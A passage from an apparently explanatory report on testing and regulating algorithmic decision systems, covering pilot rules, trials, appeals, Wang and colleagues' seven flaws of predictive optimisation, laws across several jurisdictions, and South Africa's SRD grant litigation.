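Suppose the benefits office expects 60% of the model's flags to be right. It could agree to stop the pilot if inspectors find a problem in fewer than 50 of the first 100 flagged applications. If the model is right 60% of the time, this rule would still end about 2% of such pilots by chance. If it is right only 40% of the time, the rule would end about 97% of them. Without a rule like this, managers who have spent years on a project may be tempted to continue it despite poor results.

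Even a successful pilot may not show whether people are better off. Georgia State University has stronger evidence than most institutions. In a randomised trial that Liu and colleagues cite, its advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points, or 70 extra graduates for every 1,000 students. This is a large gain, and because students were assigned at random, it is unlikely to come from existing differences between those who got the advice and those who didn't.

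The trial tested a whole advising programme, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. A university that bought similar software without paying for advisers shouldn't expect the same result, and even the full programme may not succeed at another university. But the trial did test whether the programme helped students, which matters most to them and can't be learned from any measure of accuracy.

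Trials like this are often feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 50% to 57%, a university needs about 790 students in each group. The main delay is waiting for them to graduate. Epic's new sepsis model has not yet passed such a test, since Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether it saves lives. Liu and colleagues mention another sepsis system whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial.

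### Attacks, appeals and an off switch

Before fully deploying the system, the institution should ask people who understand it to try to beat it, using the kinds of attack that applicants or suppliers might attempt. It should give them a realistic budget and repeat the exercise after major changes. A few failed attacks are only weak evidence that the system is secure. A trick that works 14% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of failing 20 times in a row, and the testers may not think of the trick that a real fraudster would use.

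The institution also needs a way to correct mistakes about individuals. Wang and colleagues argue that people should be able to see the data held about them, get an explanation of the decision and have errors corrected. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to provide this adequately. In Allegheny County, a glitch gave some families the wrong risk scores, but they couldn't complain because they didn't know. An appeals process works only if the institution also looks for errors itself and tells the people affected.

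An office can test its appeal route by submitting invented cases that contain known errors, then recording how many of the errors staff correct and how long each correction takes. If an inspection delays a payment by two weeks and an appeal takes six, the appeal comes too late to help.

Switching a system off can be harder than introducing it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms. Institutions had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly after putting them into use. The study chose varied, well-documented cases, so these figures don't show how often campaigns succeed.

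Arkansas used an algorithm that cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One recipient asked the state to return to assessments by people, and nobody could explain why the hours had fallen. The state gave up the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it. An institution can reduce the risk of a similar delay by naming an official with the power to stop the model, and by working without the model for a day to check that staff still can.

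### Illegitimate until justified

Wang and colleagues would put the whole burden of these checks on the developers and institutions that want to use predictive optimisation. They argue that people should presume such systems are illegitimate until somebody shows otherwise. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after a system is in use.

Their argument starts from a modest standard. The public accepts these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that doesn't deliver those things has no right to the power it exercises. Wang and colleagues then identify seven flaws that undermine the promises:

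1. **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, which tutoring won't prevent.
2. **The target differs from the construct.** A salesperson's sales figures don't show whether they drive away colleagues.
3. **The training data don't match the people scored.** HireVue, a hiring platform, trains models on people whom employers have already hired.
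4. **Social outcomes are hard to predict.** In one study, models with thousands of facts about each child did about as well as simple ones with a few.
5. **Adjusting the algorithm can't remove unfairness between groups.** The causes often lie outside it, in schools or workplaces.
6. **A proper appeals process is expensive.** It uses up the savings that made automation attractive.
7. **People adapt to the score.** COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can guess the safer answer.

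Each flaw arises from an ordinary step in building a model, so Wang and colleagues expect new systems to have them too. They found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems they studied. They turned the flaws into a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw. Developers should answer these questions before deployment, and campaigners can use them to challenge developers.

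The evidence for this pattern is uneven. Researchers have studied COMPAS and the Allegheny tool closely, but all seven findings against Velogica, the life-insurance system, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues reasonably blame this partly on developers' secrecy, but secrecy doesn't prove that a flaw exists. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how much harm a system does. For example, predicting dropout is one of the eight uses they criticise, yet Georgia State did something similar with good results.

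### Compared with what?

Defenders of algorithms can reply that every way of making decisions has flaws, so the fair comparison is with the process an algorithm would replace. Liu and colleagues call this process the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang, who studied how US agencies give out housing vouchers. Without a model, these agencies rank people by categories that mix several goals, such as helping people with local ties or people officials consider deserving. Interest groups can also lobby for a favoured category. Amsterdam found that caseworkers have biases too.

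This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a flaw is enough to rule out a model. In the benefits office, rejecting the model and keeping the caseworkers would mean 30 more needless inspections a month. Wang and colleagues partly agree, saying that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

But the reply doesn't show that algorithms usually do better than the existing process. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that the tool's recommendations in Allegheny County were more racially unequal than the decisions staff made before they had it. The existing process is also rarely the only alternative. The benefits office could use its simple rule, and a college with too many good applicants could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

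People can understand rules and argue about them, an advantage that accuracy figures don't capture. When Covid vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave them out by category rather than by each person's predicted risk of death. Health workers were among the first, partly because they faced more danger and partly in recognition of it. A model trained to predict deaths would not have taken into account the idea that they had earned their doses. With categories, people could see roughly when their turn would come and could object to the order.

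The comparison supports the reply's standard, but the burden of proof stays with the institution, where Wang and colleagues put it. An institution that claims a model will improve on its staff has the records, budget and power to test that claim, and the people it scores do not. It should also have to measure its existing process, because otherwise it can't know whether the model is better. Banning any use until the evidence is complete would go too far, because it would have prevented the Georgia State trial. The presumption against use makes more sense if it allows limited trials and blocks general use until they succeed.

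The evidence required should depend on the stakes. Wang and colleagues want more justification from governments than from private firms, more when people can't go elsewhere, and more when a system imposes a burden than when it offers an opportunity. By that standard, a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little justification. A college that uses predictions to offer extra tutoring could reasonably start with a silent run and a small trial. A court that wants to use scores to decide who waits for trial in jail should have to pass every check in the table.

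## What does the law require before decisions are automated?

Few laws require an institution to show that an algorithm leaves people better off before using it. Most require something easier, such as a written assessment, an audit or a notice. Some laws cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while others cover any decision that a score influences.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Main requirement before use | Position in early December 2026 |
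|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | Testing and documents from the developer, and a rights assessment from some users | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, data protection | Serious decisions made solely by machine | A contract, a law or consent that permits the decision | In force since 2018 |
| Canada, federal government | Official decisions that a system makes or supports | A scored questionnaire, which sets further duties | In force |
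| US federal agencies | Serious decisions based mainly on AI | Testing and an impact assessment, unless waived | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado | Important decisions that a tool materially influences | A notice | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California, businesses | Important decisions with little or no human involvement | A risk assessment, a notice and usually a way to opt out | Notices and opt-outs due by 1 January 2027 |
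| New York City | Hiring and promotion decisions that rely heavily on a tool | An independent bias audit and a notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| UK | Serious decisions without meaningful human involvement | Safeguards, but usually no special permission | In force since February 2026 |
| Australia | Serious decisions that a computer program makes or largely shapes | A description in the privacy policy | Due to start on 10 December 2026 |

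### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and helping decide who gets public benefits. Developers of systems for these uses must identify and reduce risks, examine the training data for bias, and keep technical documents and logs. The systems must also allow human oversight and be suitably accurate and secure, including against poisoned data. For most high-risk uses, developers certify their own systems, so no outsider has to examine them first.

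Some institutions that use these tools must also assess the effect on people's rights. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers. The institutions must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to a regulator, but there is no minimum standard the results must meet.

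None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for standalone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards, national authorities that were not ready, and compliance that was proving more burdensome than expected.

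The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which EU law normally protects. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to institutions that use those systems, and it also covers other AI systems. A city can therefore run these tests now, although the AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias won't start until December 2027.

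Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban is narrow, so police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. Forecasts about places, like PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess individuals.

### When a score is itself the decision

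The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An institution can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any extensive profiling that leads to decisions with such effects.

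The obvious way around this rule is to have an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA refused to.

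The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. If a bank still lent to half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their files, the score would probably not count as the decision. An institution that says its staff decide should therefore record how often they depart from the score.

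In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court said that explaining how different data would have changed the result might help, but that a formula alone would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

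### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support official decisions. It asks about such things as the people affected, the data and how easily the department could reverse a decision. Each answer earns points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the system's level:

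| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Can the system make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Minor, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | No |
| IV | 76–100% | Very serious, permanent and irreversible | No |

From level II upwards, the department must also have outside experts review the system. The requirements for explanations and staff training become stricter as the level rises.

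A second set of questions covers precautions, such as consultation and plans to test for bias. If a department gets at least 80% of the available points for these, it can reduce its risk score by 15%:

final score = 0.85 × original score

Suppose a benefits tool scores 56%, which puts it in level III. With enough precautions, its score falls to 47.6%, which is level II, and an official no longer has to make the final decision. Any level III tool with an original score up to about 58% can drop to level II this way.

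The system usefully reserves the strictest duties for the most serious decisions, and departments must publish their results. But each department answers questions about its own project, and precautions earn points whether or not they work. The score is better understood as a way to assign duties than as a measure of risk.

### The United States: tests, audits and notices

The US rules for federal agencies come closest to requiring evidence. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system under realistic conditions, assess its expected benefits and risks, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that doesn't comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements,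 for example if they would seriously obstruct important work. The memo also gives the people affected no right to sue.

Colorado has moved away from requiring checks before use. Its 2024 AI law would have made companies assess the impact of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state repealed it before it took effect, after the federal government and industry complained that it was too prescriptive (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). The replacement, which became law on 14 May 2026, drops the duties to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It should take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed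 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, mostly gives people rights after a decision has gone against them. Before the decision, a company only has to tell people that it uses an automated tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can have wrong facts corrected, but not a prediction or a score. They can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision and "does not default to the system output". The company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

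Colorado's law is broader in one respect than the EU rule on solely automated decisions. It applies whenever a score or ranking affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on each case. But it excludes technology used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a tool like the model in the invented benefits office. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new rights.

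The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions apply only if a business uses technology to replace, or nearly replace, human decision-making. A business can avoid them by giving the decision to someone who understands the output, considers other information and has the power to change the result. If the rules apply, people can usually opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human or meets another exception. Businesses must also assess the privacy risks before using such technology for important decisions.

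In New York City, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year. The auditor divides the selection rate of each sex and racial group by that of the group selected most often. The employer must publish the ratios and notify candidates, but the audit law doesn't forbid using a tool with poor results. The audit also doesn't check whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

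### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK inherited the GDPR and then loosened it. Since February 2026, UK organisations have not needed one of the three legal grounds for most serious automated decisions. They must still tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and allow them to ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The change gives organisations more freedom to automate, but leaves people to discover mistakes and complain about them.

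In Australia, organisations covered by federal privacy law will soon have to say in their privacy policies what kinds of serious decisions they use computer programs to make. This is a modest response to the Robodebt scandal. From 2015, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, including the months when they were entitled to benefits. Under the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

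Robodebt did this without machine learning, so a law covering only AI might have missed it. In 2023, a royal commission recommended a proper legal framework for automated government decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the attorney-general will lead work on new rules, but for now Australia mainly requires disclosure.

### Do institutions comply?

The best evidence, from New York City, is discouraging. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered. This discretion makes it almost impossible for outsiders to measure compliance.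 It also gives an employer whose audit went badly a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

The city enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it received only two in the first two years. That is little evidence of compliance, because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Agencies that enforce such laws need to look for violations themselves as well as respond to complaints.

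Public registers of algorithms have similar gaps. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that central government bodies were using or considering, and found only 5% of them in the national register. The UK's register had 33 entries in January 2025, almost a year after the government made registration compulsory for its departments. It has grown since, but readers can't tell from the number of entries how many tools are missing.

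Even a detailed entry can mislead. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register page for Smart Check lists the model's data sources and the assessments the city carried out, and marks the model as "out of use". But the page, last changed in September 2025, still presents the findings from before the pilot, including that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. It leaves out the pilot's results, which undermined both claims, so a reader who relied on the register would not know why Amsterdam abandoned the model.

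Courts have sometimes enforced the rules more effectively. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court heard a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after automated fraud checks. Uber said its staff had reviewed the removals, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. But the drivers had to sue to establish this, and few people can afford to sue over a refused loan or a delayed benefit.

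### Appeals in South Africa's relief grant case

An appeal can correct a machine's mistake only if the person appealing can submit evidence that the machine did not have. South Africa's rules for its Social Relief of Distress grant barred applicants from submitting such evidence. The grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million adults who can't support themselves (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

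People can apply for the grant only online. The social security agency compares their details with government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and asks banks how much money entered their accounts that month. Under rules introduced in 2022, the bank check overrode the databases if the results differed. Applicants with income above a limit, later set at R624 a month, did not qualify.

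The grant is meant to depend on whether someone can support themselves, but the bank check measures deposits. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might be a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. A person who borrowed R700 for a funeral would therefore appear to have too much income. They could appeal, but the rules barred any evidence not supplied with the application, so they couldn't send in the loan agreement.

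Nobody knows exactly how many eligible people the checks exclude. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate relied on officials' statements that the unemployment data were one to two years old, and it predates the 2022 rules. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when those rules came in, but the rules also lowered the income limit, so the automated checks can't account for the whole drop.

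The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable way to verify income and prevent fraud on a large scale. It estimated that ignoring loans and gifts could cost up to R60 billion a year, and argued that a broader appeal process would deal with any mistakes. The government conceded in court that the existing appeal process was too narrow. Judge Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards, but said they must be reasonable and fair.

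In January 2025 the judge declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The judgment also required the agency to accept new evidence in appeals (Fasken, 2025), but it did not make automation itself unlawful. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* that the judge also thought the system was designed to keep people out. If so, the exclusions were not simply unintended harm. The Treasury denied any such purpose and said the checks were meant only to remove people who did not qualify.

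The government appealed, and Damons reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* says that the government put the cost of obeying the High Court at up to R139 billion a year, and that the appeal judges questioned whether online applications shut out people without phones or internet access. The R139 billion covers more than better checks, because the High Court also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends a court's order, so the 2025 ruling has probably brought little practical benefit so far to the people the system wrongly refused.

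*Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that checks without human review can't capture how people with informal livelihoods get by. But in March 2023, Sassa approved 8.3 million of 14 million applicants, and spending ten minutes reviewing each of the other 5.7 million would take about 950,000 hours. A better definition of income would prevent many mistakes, and officials could then concentrate on people who appeal with new evidence.

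### Cost, paperwork and delay

Businesses object that assessments are expensive, especially for small firms, and this objection helped to weaken Colorado's law. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors of the replacement law replied that a person refused a job or a home deserves to know why and to correct mistakes, and that the law can require this without being "onerous". But explanations after a refusal can't replace tests beforehand, because an explanation wouldn't reveal a bias like the one in the hospital's cost score.

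Skipping the tests can also be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) describes a Michigan system whose findings of unemployment benefit fraud were wrong 85% of the time. Checking a random sample of 100 findings before anyone acted on them would have exposed this error rate. Governments can limit the burden, as Canada does, by reserving the most expensive duties for the most serious decisions.

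There is more evidence for the objection that assessments become a formality. Amsterdam completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide for Smart Check. Supporters can reply that consultation changed the design, but the model's flaws emerged only in the live pilot. Lawmakers could therefore require institutions to publish the results of a limited trial as well as their assessments.

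It is reasonable to worry about delaying an algorithm that would help people, but a law can limit the delay by allowing small trials early. The EU's postponement instead delays the rules for standalone systems, giving companies and regulators 16 more months to prepare. Institutions can keep using those systems in the meantime, and the people they score have to rely on older laws.
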